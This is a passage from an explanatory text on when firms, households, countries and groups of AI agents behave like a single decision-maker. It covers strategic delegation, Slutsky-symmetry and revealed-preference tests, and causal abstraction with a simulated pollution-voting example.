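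### What brings the parts together

Someone who owns the results of his work has less reason to neglect the parts that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food restaurants owned by franchisees with those owned by the chain. Franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest, whereas the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no bonus on sales or profit. The chain can safely give a franchisee a strong incentive to sell because he also bears the loss if he lets the restaurant run down. However, ownership unites the restaurant but not the chain, since the franchisee has little reason to do work that benefits only the other outlets.

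A bonus can sometimes buy agreement. Suppose the head of production's favourite project is worth 3 to him personally. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a bonus worth 3, paid if the chosen project is profitable for the company, is enough to make him recommend the chief executive's favourite. With a smaller bonus, he still recommends his own favourite whenever the two differ. The method depends on measuring profit reliably. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office left the mature businesses largely alone and paid their managers by results. It intervened much more in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where suitable bonuses were harder to design.

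Companies can also select and train people who already agree with their leader. In the earlier example, raising the rate of agreement from 50 to 80 per cent increases the share of the chief executive's favourite projects from 51 to 64 per cent, even if nobody investigates more. But the agreement may not last. The founders of the international accounting board chose members with similar views, who later split over market prices. The prospect of promotion may also help, since a division head who hopes to run the whole company has a reason to consider the other divisions. However, it also gives people something to lobby for.

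Shared identity could unite an organisation further if members came to count the company's success as their own. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a manager who has exactly the company's goals needs no bonus. But people may identify with their division instead. An inspector who is proud to belong to the safety division may fight the production division harder. Even complete agreement on goals would not prevent the loss of control that Williamson described, because messages can change as people pass them on.

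### Why an owner may want a manager with different goals

So far the chief executive has wanted her subordinates to share her goals. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) shows that an owner who cares only about profit may deliberately give a manager a different goal. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers had published a similar idea in 1985.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 60 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 10 units. The price is 40, and each firm earns 100.

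Now suppose each owner can base her manager's pay partly on sales revenue before the managers choose their outputs. If profit has a weight of 80 per cent and sales 20 per cent, the manager counts only 80 per cent of the firm's costs. He behaves as if a unit cost 24 instead of 30, so he produces more. The rival manager knows about this contract and expects a lower price, so he produces less. If only one owner pays her manager this way, her firm produces 14 units and its rival 8. The table shows each firm's profit.

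| | Firm 2 pays for profit only | Firm 2 pays partly for sales |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 pays for profit only | 100 each | Firm 1: 64, firm 2: 112 |
| Firm 1 pays partly for sales | Firm 1: 112, firm 2: 64 | 72 each |

Each owner does better by rewarding sales, whatever the other does. Both therefore reward sales, and each firm produces 12 units and earns 72. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the two divisions that inflated their budgets. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners can reward any mixture of profit and sales. With these figures, 80% profit and 20% sales is the only mixture at which neither owner gains by changing her own manager's contract.

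A monopolist would not do this, because she has no rival manager to influence. In the same market, she would produce 15 units and earn 225. If she gave her manager the 80 to 20 contract, he would produce 18 and she would earn 216. The distortion is also small when a firm has many rivals. With two firms in this market, each manager would behave as if a unit cost 6 less than it does. The difference would be about 2.7 with ten firms and 0.3 with a hundred.

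The direction of the distortion depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd find that owners penalise managers for sales when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. Each manager then charges more, which encourages the rival to do the same, and both firms earn higher profits than if their managers maximised profit. Sklivas (1987) reached the same conclusions about both kinds of competition.

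The theory requires managers to know one another's contracts, since a secret incentive to sell could not make a rival cut back. Fershtman and Judd also assume that the owners are uncertain about demand or costs. Without that uncertainty, each owner could order her manager to produce 10 units, and neither would gain by changing that order. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin estimated how executives' pay varied with profits and sales, and the results did not confirm the theory's predictions.

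Where the theory does hold, the goal a firm appears to have depends on the game it is in. An observer could model each of the two firms as one agent that values sales as well as profit, and would correctly predict that each produces 12 units. But if the firms merged, their new owner would have no rival to influence and would reward only profit. Total output would fall from 24 units to 15, whereas an observer who assumed that the merged firm still valued sales as much would predict 18.

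## Do an organisation's choices reveal how many decision-makers it has?

How a company's purchases change with prices is more informative about whether one person or several make its decisions than its approval rates for single projects, which can't distinguish the two cases. Economists who study households have worked out how purchases should respond to prices when there is one decision-maker, and how that response should differ when there are two or more. They usually know only what the whole household bought, much as an outsider may know only what a company spends.

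### How one buyer responds to prices

Suppose the ministry gives the energy company a fixed budget, which it spends on sensors, training and turbine parts. If sensors become more expensive, the company changes its purchases for two reasons: sensors now cost more relative to everything else, and the budget buys less overall. To remove the second effect, imagine that the ministry raises the budget by just enough for the company to afford what it bought before. The changes that remain go into a table called the Slutsky matrix, with a row for each good and a column for each price. The entry for good *i* and price *j* is

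*s*ᵢⱼ = ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ · ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*x*,

where *q* stands for quantities, *p* for prices and *x* for total spending. The first term is the effect of a small price rise on purchases of good *i*, and the second adds back what the company would buy with the compensation.

If the company has a single utility function, this table is symmetric. For example, if raising the price of sensors by 1 makes it buy 3 more hours of training, raising the price of training by 1 must make it buy 3 more sensors. This follows from how prices affect the minimum cost of keeping the company equally satisfied. When the price of sensors rises slightly, the minimum cost rises in proportion to the number of sensors it buys. The number of sensors is therefore the slope of the minimum cost as the sensor price changes, and the hours of training are its slope as the training price changes. Each of the two entries measures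 how one slope responds to the other price. They are equal because the minimum cost after both price changes doesn't depend on which price changes first.

### What a second decision-maker adds

In the collective model, the table would still be symmetric if the divisions' weights were fixed, but prices can change those weights by shifting bargaining power. *Decision-making by households* (Hotz, Peet and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of a farming family in which each person grows a different crop. When the price of one crop rises, the person who grows it matters more to the family and has better prospects elsewhere, so they may gain influence over what the family buys.

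Suppose that each good the energy company buys costs 1, and that a small shift of power towards the safety division makes the company buy 3 more sensors, 1 hour less training and 2 fewer turbine parts. Suppose also that a compensated rise in the price of sensors or turbine parts shifts power towards safety by 1 unit, while a compensated rise in the price of training shifts it away from safety by 2 units. Multiplying the two effects gives the changes in purchases that come from bargaining power alone.

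| Extra purchases of | Sensor price rises | Training price rises | Turbine part price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| Training | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Turbine parts | −2 | 4 | −2 |

This table is not symmetric, since the effect of training prices on sensors is −6 while the effect of sensor prices on training is −1. But every row is a multiple of the pattern 1, −2, 1. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns needed to build all its rows, so the rank here is one. It would still be one if the company bought a hundred goods, because prices affect the bargain only by changing a single number, the balance of power between the two divisions.

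It takes two numbers to describe the relative power of three members, so they can produce a deviation of rank two. In general, *k* members who bargain efficiently produce a symmetric table plus a deviation of rank at most *k* − 1. Browning and Chiappori derived this condition in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), assuming nothing about how the members reach agreement except that the result is efficient.

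Economists can't observe the symmetric part and the deviation separately, but they can remove the symmetric part by subtracting from each entry the one opposite it across the diagonal. The resulting table has rank at most 2(*k* − 1), which is two for a couple. Any household would meet this limit with four goods or fewer, so the test needs at least five.

The rank gives only a minimum number of decision-makers. If the deviation has rank two and the household is efficient, at least three people have a say. There may be more, because two members whose influence changes purchases in the same way add only one pattern between them. Browning and colleagues apply this to whether children help to decide. If the deviation has rank one, children may still have a say, but rank two rules out a household in which only the two parents decide.

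### When members do not cooperate

The count also depends on members bargaining efficiently. *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models* (Lechene and Preston, 2000) studies couples in which each partner spends a separate income, taking the other's spending as given. Some goods are private and others, such as heating, benefit both. If both partners pay towards every shared good, the deviation from Slutsky symmetry has rank at most two. If one of them pays nothing towards some shared goods, the rank is generally higher. A deviation of rank two could therefore come from three people who bargain efficiently or from two who don't cooperate.

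Two members who don't cooperate can even look exactly like one agent. Suppose the company's two divisions have budgets of 7 and 5, which they spend on their own equipment and on a shared computer system. Both cost 1 per unit. Each division's score is the amount of its own equipment multiplied by the size of the shared system. In the Nash equilibrium, the richer division pays 3 towards the system and the poorer one pays 1. Each then has 4 units of equipment and shares a system of size 4, so each scores 16. If each spent 3 on equipment and they put the remaining 6 into the system, both would score 18.

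An outsider who saw only the company's total purchases could not detect this waste. As long as both divisions contribute, the company spends a third of its money on the system and two thirds on equipment, whatever the prices. A single agent with a suitable utility function would do the same. Lechene and Preston note that the deviation from symmetry disappears for preferences of this type. So a symmetric table doesn't prove that the company has one decision-maker, or even that its members cooperate.

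### Couples and single people

Browning and Chiappori tested the theory on surveys of Canadian household spending. They rejected symmetry for couples, whose spending departed from it by more than chance would plausibly produce, but not for people living alone. They did not reject the collective model for couples.

The comparison with single people makes this result much more persuasive. An economist can wrongly reject symmetry by choosing a poor formula for demand or by grouping goods badly, but the same mistakes should also affect the results for single people. In a 2010 review, Browning and colleagues report that Kapan reached the same conclusions with Turkish data from a period of high inflation, when relative prices varied a great deal. However, Kapan did not reject the one-agent model for traditional rural families. He and another group of researchers also found that children over 16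 took part in household decisions.

The Indonesian evidence is less clear. Hotz and colleagues used repeated surveys of about 4,500 households in Central Java and grouped the households by number of adults. For single adults, they rejected symmetry at the 10 per cent level but not at the stricter 5 per cent level. For households with more adults, they rejected it decisively, and in some tests they also rejected efficient bargaining.

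But their three methods of testing the rank often disagreed. When they divided the larger households into three groups and repeated the analysis, they rejected symmetry for every group, including single adults. This weakens the comparison that made the Canadian result convincing. For households with three or more adults, two of the three methods were consistent with only two people deciding. Hotz and colleagues take this as a sign that only a few of the adults in large households have authority. That is plausible, but hard to establish with tests that disagree.

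The collective model's success with couples is also limited evidence that they bargain efficiently. Browning and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely tested it in rich countries against other models with several decision-makers. They regard Christopher Udry's 1996 study of household production as the most convincing evidence of inefficiency.

### Changing power without changing tastes

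Economists can also test whether a household's purchases depend on distribution factors, which shift power between its members but don't change their tastes or the total budget. Under a one-agent model, these factors should not affect what the household buys. This test doesn't require prices to vary. The most common version tests income pooling, the claim that only the household's total income matters, not who receives it.

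In 1977 the British government replaced a child tax allowance, which mostly benefited fathers, with a payment to mothers. For a family with two children, the payment was worth about 8 per cent of average male earnings. Lundberg and colleagues found that spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's. Hotchkiss objected that women in childless couples had also started to spend more on clothes, but Ward-Batts reanalysed the episode with more detailed data and defended the original finding. Duflo studied South Africa's extension of state pensions to much of its black population and found that payments to grandmothers greatly improved the health of girls in the household, while the same payments to grandfathers had no significant effect.

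Reforms like these are better evidence than a simple comparison of families. In Brazil, Thomas found that children were healthier when more of the household's unearned income came from the mother. But mothers who plan further ahead may save more, which raises their unearned income, and also spend more on their children. That would explain the pattern without any shift of power. Browning and colleagues add that the studies they list all found an effect, perhaps partly because journal editors are less interested in studies that find none. They still consider the evidence against income pooling overwhelming.

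With two or more distribution factors, economists can also test whether bargaining is efficient. Suppose the chair of the energy company's board alternates between the heads of the two divisions, and the safety division has an extra vote in some years. When safety holds the chair, the company buys 4 more sensors and 2 fewer turbine parts. If the company buys 2 more sensors because of the extra vote, it should also buy 1 fewer turbine part. Both changes affect purchases only through the balance of power, so the ratio of their effects must be the same for every good. If the extra vote instead results in 3 fewer turbine parts, the two divisions don't bargain efficiently, a third decision-maker is involved, or one of the changes affected more than the balance of power.

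Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix applied this test to American couples' working hours. Wives worked less and husbands worked more where the ratio of men to women was higher, and also where divorce laws favoured women. The two factors' effects on wives' and husbands' hours were close enough to proportional that the researchers did not reject the collective model. Divorce laws had no significant effect on single people's hours, which supports the view that the laws affected couples' hours by changing bargaining power.

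### Why income pooling does not settle the matter

Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2004), in *Collective and unitary models*, argue that many researchers were wrong to treat a failure of income pooling as a refutation of the one-agent model. They propose calling a household unitary if it responds to prices as a single maximiser would, even if it does not pool income. Whether a household is unitary then depends on what changes the members' weights in its decisions.

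| Weights depend on | Does it matter who receives the income? | Do purchases respond to prices as one maximiser's would? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, total spending and who receives the income | Yes | No |
| Prices and total spending | No | No |
| Who receives the income | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | Yes |

The third row shows that a household can respond to prices like one agent without pooling its income. For any given division of income, its weights are fixed, and it has a single utility function. The second row shows the opposite, a household that pools income but doesn't respond to prices like one agent. Browning and colleagues find it hard to imagine a decision process that would produce this second case. But pooling is weak evidence of unity for another reason too. If the ministry moves 1 from the richer division to the poorer one in our computer example, each has 6 and pays 2 towards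 the system. The company's purchases don't change, although the divisions still don't cooperate. (Pooling breaks down if one division has less than 4, because it then stops contributing.)

Part of the disagreement is about words, since researchers who require a single utility function to hold however income is divided will say that the household in the third row has several decision-makers. In practice, the choice of model depends on what the analyst wants to predict. If the energy company's weights depend only on who chairs the board, a one-agent model can predict how the company will respond to the price of steel under the present chair, but not what it will buy under the next one. Even after the chair changes, purchases alone may not show whether the new chair changed the balance of power or brought different tastes.

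Some households also pass both tests because their members would spend extra money in the same way. If each partner would spend half of any extra income on food and half on clothes, moving income between them doesn't change the household's total purchases, however much they quarrel over who gets it.

### Purchases that no single buyer would make

The Slutsky tests require an estimated formula for demand. Revealed-preference tests instead check a list of actual purchases for contradictions. If a buyer chooses one basket when another is cheaper, we infer that it prefers the first. If it later chooses the second when the first is cheaper, no single utility function in which more goods give higher utility can explain both choices.

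*The collective model of household consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2005) extends the idea to households with two members. We can adapt its numerical example to the energy company's purchases over three months. Each cell lists the figures for sensors, training and turbine parts, in that order.

| Month | Prices | Quantities bought |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 |
| February | 2, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 8 |
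| March | 1, 5, 2 | 1, 8, 2 |

The company spends 45 each month. In January it could have bought February's basket for 20, so a single maximiser must prefer January's basket. But in February it could have bought January's basket for 23, so it must also prefer February's. One agent with fixed tastes could not have made both choices, but two divisions could have, if the safety division decided in January and the production division in February. Each would have picked its own favourite, and the choices would be inconsistent only because a different division made each one.

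Adding March rules out two efficient members as well. With two divisions and three baskets, at least one basket is neither division's favourite. Suppose it is March's, because safety prefers what it got in January and production prefers what it got in February. At March's prices, the company could have bought both of those baskets for 20 + 23 = 43. It could therefore have given each division what it preferred and had 2 left over, so its actual purchase was not efficient. The same argument works for the other two months. (It assumes that neither division minds the other having more.)

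Any set of purchases could have been made by a group of this kind with at least as many members as there are purchases, since a different member could have decided each one. In the *Supplement to “The Collective Model of Household Consumption”* (2007), Cherchye and colleagues prove that purchases can rule out efficient choice by *M* members only if there are at least *M* + 1 goods and *M* + 1 purchases.

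*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) applied these tests to Russian households, each observed eight times between 1994 and 2003. Each household was tested separately, so differences in taste between households could not cause a failure. All 108 single people passed the one-agent test. Of the 148 couples, 31 failed it, but all of them passed the two-member test.

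That last result is weaker than it sounds. The 117 couples who passed the one-agent test were bound to pass the two-member test too. In 21 of the remaining 31 couples, only two of the eight observations were involved in any contradiction, and two members can explain any two purchases. That left 10 couples who could still have failed. Cherchye and colleagues warn that the general two-member model may be too permissive for real data to contradict. The one-agent test can also be too permissive, because it detects a contradiction only when prices change in a way that exposes one, so the 117 couples who passed may include many with two decision-makers.

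### From households to companies and states

In principle, these tests apply to any group that chooses efficiently within a budget. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008) say in *An Afriat Theorem for the Collective Model of Household Consumption* that their results extend to larger groups. They also mention a similar model of firms that make several products, but it is meant for studying the savings from making products together, not for counting decision-makers.

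The first difficulty with companies is that their own orders can raise the prices they pay. A family has little effect on the price of bread, but an energy company negotiates with its turbine suppliers and may buy from them only once in several years. A government's choices are even harder to fit into the theory. Treaties and safer borders have no market price, and without prices an analyst can't calculate which alternatives the government could have afforded.

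Organisations also have many members, who change over time. To show that a board of twelve did not bargain efficiently, an analyst would need data on at least thirteen purchases and thirteen goods. If each annual budget counted as one purchase, many of the original directors would probably have left by the thirteenth. An inconsistency between early and late purchases might then show only that one sole decision-maker had replaced another.

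Distribution factors carry over to organisations better, because they don't require prices, but power there rarely changes by accident. After an explosion at a plant, the ministry may promote the head of safety, and the company may buy more sensors. The promotion could have caused the purchases, or the explosion could have caused both. An election may give a different party control of the defence ministry because voters already wanted a different defence policy. A chair that rotates on a fixed date provides better evidence, since the date has nothing to do with what the company needs that year. Even then, finding no effect wouldn't prove that the divisions share a goal, because divisions that can pay each other may choose the same projects whoever is in charge.

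Companies are easier to study than households in one respect, because their accounts often record which division used what, whereas family surveys seldom record who consumed what. Browning and colleagues show that if each member has at least one good that only he or she uses, economists can generally work out from purchases how changes in prices and income affect each member's welfare. But this works only if the members' relative power varies. If it never changes, economists can infer the members' combined utility function from purchases, but not how it divides between them. So when the balance of power between a company's divisions is stable, a one-agent model describes its purchases best, but an outsider who knows only what the company buys will find it hardest to learn what each division wants.

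## When does a one-agent model predict how an organisation reacts to change?

An outsider who knows only what a company buys often can't tell how many decision-makers it has. She can learn more by changing something, or waiting for something to change, and checking whether the company reacts as a single decision-maker would. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. A group counts as a collective agent if a simple model with one rational, goal-directed decision-maker gives the same results as a detailed model of all the members, both in ordinary times and after changes to the members' circumstances.

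The definition concerns only behaviour, so the members need not share intentions or even know that they form a group. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a combination of harmless AI systems could have goals that none of them has alone. Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly interested in AI, but the definition applies equally to companies and countries.

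### Causal models and interventions

A causal model lists variables and gives a rule for how each one's causes determine it. In a small model of the energy company, the price of electricity might determine how many plants the production division requests, and the request might determine how many the board approves. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rules for the other variables unchanged. If the ministry dictates a request for two plants, the board responds as it would to any other request for two plants, but nobody can learn anything about the price of electricity from the request any more.

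Interventions can also change the rules. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore describe a group in two layers, one for what happens and one for the rules that produce it, including how each member chooses. One rule may depend on another. For example, if the board starts to halve every request, the production division will probably start to double its requests.

A simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one if we get the same answer whether we intervene in the detailed model and translate the result into the simple model's terms, or translate the intervention first and apply it to the simple model. In our earlier example, the company builds one plant because its two divisions' scores for that option have the highest average, 6.5. Suppose the ministry offers the production division a reward that raises its score for two plants from 10 to 14. In the detailed model, the average for two plants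 rises to 7, so the company builds two. In the one-agent model, the reward adds 2 to the company's score for two plants, so it also predicts two plants. The one-agent model is a good abstraction for rewards like this. But if the ministry instead gives production much more power, the company still builds two plants, while a one-agent model with fixed scores predicts one.

Some totals make bad abstractions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once considered important for heart disease. The paper explains that experiments with diets that raised total cholesterol gave conflicting results because there are two types, one harmful and one protective, and a diet can raise either. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore doesn't describe a single intervention, and neither does "raise the company's budget" if it matters which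 division gets the money.

A simple model can also match ordinary behaviour and still predict wrongly when someone intervenes. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, trained simple models to approximate a detailed simulation of an epidemic. Models trained only on runs without interventions could misjudge the effects of interventions and lead policymakers to choose worse policies. When the training included the effects of interventions, the simple models followed the full simulation closely.

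### What counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that blocks a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

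Jørgensen and colleagues build on this work. They define a decision-maker as an agent with a certain utility function if the way it chooses is best for that function no matter what rules govern everything else. (They also allow other standards of rationality.) This alone would make everything an agent, because a constant utility function scores every option the same, so any choice counts as best. A description that uses such a function fits any behaviour and therefore makes no predictions.

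To exclude these cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two sets of circumstances, even when it has the same information. This rules out the rock, but not every empty description. A company that switched from gas to wind whenever the ministry redesigned its logo would respond to circumstances, and a constant utility function would still fit its behaviour. As with Dennett's lectern, the analyst also needs a utility function that some behaviour could contradict.

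### A pair that seeks what neither part seeks

Some AI systems that learn by trial and error have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, so it does equally well by correctly predicting a low reward or a high one. The actor's goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, whether or not the prediction is true, so neither part has the goal of getting a high reward.

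Suppose the world has two states. "Up" brings a reward 90 per cent of the time, and "down" brings one 10 per cent of the time. Action A leads to "up" 20 per cent of the time, and action B 70 per cent of the time. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.66 for B, so the actor chooses B. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices.

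The example comes from Kenton and colleagues, who used it to explain a modelling mistake. If an analyst treats the critic as the only agent, a standard method for finding incentives implies the system has no reason to influence the state or the reward, although it clearly steers towards both. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser model with one reward-seeking agent would also be accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is an abstraction of the actor-critic pair, so its predictions stay correct when someone changes how actions affect the state or how the state affects the reward.

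A company could work the same way. Suppose a forecasting office earns bonuses for accurate profit forecasts, and a projects office must choose whichever project has the highest forecast. Nobody in either office needs to care about profit, but the company will still pursue it and change its projects when the market changes.

The one-agent model fails if someone interferes with the company's forecasts. If a turbine supplier bribes the forecasters to exaggerate the profits from gas, the company will build gas plants that lose money, which a profit-seeking agent with the same knowledge of the market would not do. The one-agent model can't represent the bribe because it doesn't include the forecasters as a separate part.

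The proof also assumes that the critic is right about actions the actor doesn't take, though the critic's goal doesn't require this. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.1 for B. The actor then chooses A, and the critic's prediction of 0.26 for A proves accurate on average. Neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair settles on A, the worse action. Similarly, a company could keep choosing worse projects if its forecasting office never learns how the rejected ones would have done.

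### When a shared goal or a fixed rule is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example in which two agents with the same utility function aren't equivalent to one agent. Suppose the company's two divisions each choose between an old computer system and a new one. Both get 1 if they both keep the old system, 2 if they both adopt the new one, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent would always choose the new system for both. But two divisions that each respond to the other could stay with the old one, just as our earlier team could remain idle, so a one-agent model leaves out that possibility.

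The difficulty disappears if each division assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then adopt the new system, and the one-agent model is correct. Whether members with the same goal form one agent can therefore depend on how they expect each other to respond. Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents can't distinguish these cases, because it always merges decision-makers that share a utility function. The researchers regard this as an error to correct.

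Sometimes we can rule out a collective agent by looking at the parts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group's decision can't be the choice of a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

1. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one, and every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model.
2. The simple model keeps all the detail about whatever directly influences the group's decision.
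3. The rules that produce the members' decisions never change, whatever happens to the other rules.

For example, suppose each plant manager follows a rule book that tells him to add capacity when the price of electricity exceeds 50. He responds to the price, but he would follow the same rule if new capacity had started to lose money at that price. A collection of such managers can't form an agent that would change its rule. (The managers together with the head office that writes the rule book might, since head office could rewrite it. Kenton and colleagues likewise deny that a finished thermostat is an agent, but count the thermostat together with its design process as one.)

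The second condition matters because a model that omits detail can make fixed rules seem to adapt. Suppose the managers build when gas is expensive but not when coal is, and the simple model records only that "fuel is expensive". If coal used to be the expensive fuel and now gas is, the company will appear to have changed its policy, although no manager has changed their rule.

The proposition holds in only one direction, because members who adapt may still fail to form an agent, like the two divisions with their computer systems. Jørgensen and colleagues say that a fuller theory of when collective agents arise is still to come.

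### Five countries vote on pollution

To measure how closely a group resembles one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The smallest country has 99 citizens and the largest has 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is her own country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from one citizen to the next. She gains from her country's pollution up to a point and loses from the world's. The interventions lower citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or a campaign might.

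The one-agent model gives each country a utility function of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². In a Nash equilibrium among the countries, each one pollutes

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*) · *Q*.

The model predicts how one country will react to a change in another. Suppose there are only two countries, each with *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.5. Each pollutes 2.5. If a tax lowers the first country's *A* to 8, its pollution falls to 1.75, and the second country's rises to 2.75 because the world total is now lower.

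The simulation compared three ways of voting. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions, and the country chooses the level of pollution with the highest total utility. The mechanism removes any reason to lie, typically by charging each citizen for the loss her report causes to others. In median voting, each citizen names a level and the country adopts the middle one. In the third method, a randomly chosen citizen decides alone.

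Jørgensen and colleagues first estimated how strongly each country reacts to world pollution (*D*/*B*) by changing preferences only in other countries. For the random dictator, they used the average citizen's value instead, because the random choice of dictators would have distorted the estimate. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' appetites for pollution (*A*/*B*). The table shows the average error on 500 new interventions, summed over the five countries. The baseline assumes that the interventions have no effect.

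| Voting method | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

If every citizen had average values, the five countries together would pollute about 8.3 before any intervention. The errors for the first two methods are therefore only about 1 or 2 per cent of the total.

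### How much the simulation shows

The first result holds because adding up citizens' utilities of the assumed form gives a country's utility of the same form, so each country behaves exactly like one agent under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. The remaining error comes from the neural network. Jørgensen and colleagues call the mechanism unrealistic and use it as a simple case with a known answer.

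With median voting, the assumed utility function is not guaranteed to fit. If the same citizen were always in the middle, her utility function would serve as the country's. But an intervention can change who is in the middle, and the new person may care more or less about world pollution. The low error suggests that such changes make the predictions only slightly less accurate.

However, the one-agent model can fit almost anything. We can make any set of pollution levels the countries' Nash equilibrium by choosing appetites that give each country an *A*/*B* of 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*) · *Q*). In the two-country example, suppose the second country had reacted to the tax abroad by cutting its pollution to 2, in which case the first would also pollute 2. We could fit this by lowering the second country's appetite from 10 to 8, even though none of its citizens had changed their preferences. The simulation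 allows this because the network sets each country's appetite using changes to all 1,000 citizens, including foreigners.

So the low error for median voting shows that pollution depends on citizens' preferences in a regular way that a network can learn. It is much weaker evidence that each country acts as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues don't compare their model with a network that predicts pollution without treating countries as agents, and such a network might do just as well.

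Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have met the same problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any neural network if translations between them are unrestricted. The paper also reports a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and language models with random settings, which couldn't do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) replies that a good explanation should also predict what a system does in new circumstances. A harder test for the simulated countries would let each country's appetite depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the model predicts reactions to new kinds of change abroad.

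The random dictator method gives a poor result even though every country is exactly one agent, its dictator, after each draw. Someone who knew who the dictators were could predict pollution very well. The network isn't given this information, so it has to make one prediction for many possible dictators. Even an observer who knew the exact probability of every outcome would have large errors on this measure. The method fails because the country's goal changes at random from one draw to the next, much as a company's might if it kept replacing its chief executive.

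These results come from a simulation in which citizens know what they want and countries reach equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and put simplicity before realism. It gives analysts a way to measure unity, but no evidence about how united real countries are.

### The choice of boundary and goal

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices made by the observer. Under the definition the paper adopts, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on the observer's choices.

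An observer of the energy company must decide whether the contractors who run a plant are inside its boundary. Whether the company is the source of its decisions may depend on whether her model includes the ministry's private instructions. She also needs a principle for telling real goals from empty ones like the lectern's. Finally, if the company follows the same rule in every market, she must decide whether a change in its output counts as adapting, or whether the rule itself has to change.

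Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that if an analyst leaves a decision out of the model, their method may label one of that decision's effects as the decision instead. For example, an analyst who omits the chief executive's orders could mistake the plant managers' obedience for choices of their own.

Some of these choices are better than others for a given purpose, although Abel and colleagues describe them as arbitrary. They suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, once the observer has fixed the company's boundary, its supposed goal and the changes she cares about, whether her predictions come true depends on how the company reacts.

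### Unity as a matter of degree

A one-agent model will rarely match a real organisation exactly, so an analyst needs to know how large its errors are. Dyer and colleagues measure an abstraction's error by averaging over the interventions a policymaker might make, with more weight on those she is more likely to consider. Suppose a one-agent model of the energy company mispredicts its output by 1 unit on average after a change in the price of steel, and by 8 units after a change of chair. The model's average error is then larger if she is more likely to consider changing the chair than the price of steel.

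| Expected changes | Average error |
|---|---|
| 90% steel price, 10% new chair | 1.7 |
| Half steel price, half new chair | 4.5 |
| 10% steel price, 90% new chair | 7.3 |

A steel supplier could reasonably treat this company as one agent, but a minister who is about to replace the chair should model its divisions separately. Someone who could not tolerate a large mistake might use the worst-case error instead of the average, and would then count an error of 8 however unlikely it was. Pettit's test of whether a policy outlasts the people who made it also fits this approach, with a change of staff as the intervention.

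Unity can also vary with how the members work together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a statistical test to distinguish integrated groups of AI agents from mere collections, and found that changing the agents' instructions could turn one into the other. An organisation's procedures might have a similar effect, so an analyst who measured the energy company's errors before a reform of its procedures would need to measure them again afterwards.

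## Are teams more consistent than individuals, or only more capable?

Experimenters can check how closely a group resembles one agent by giving the same task to teams and to people working alone. Teams often do better than individuals at tasks with a right answer, but there is much less evidence that their choices are more consistent.

### Teams that decide together and teams that don't

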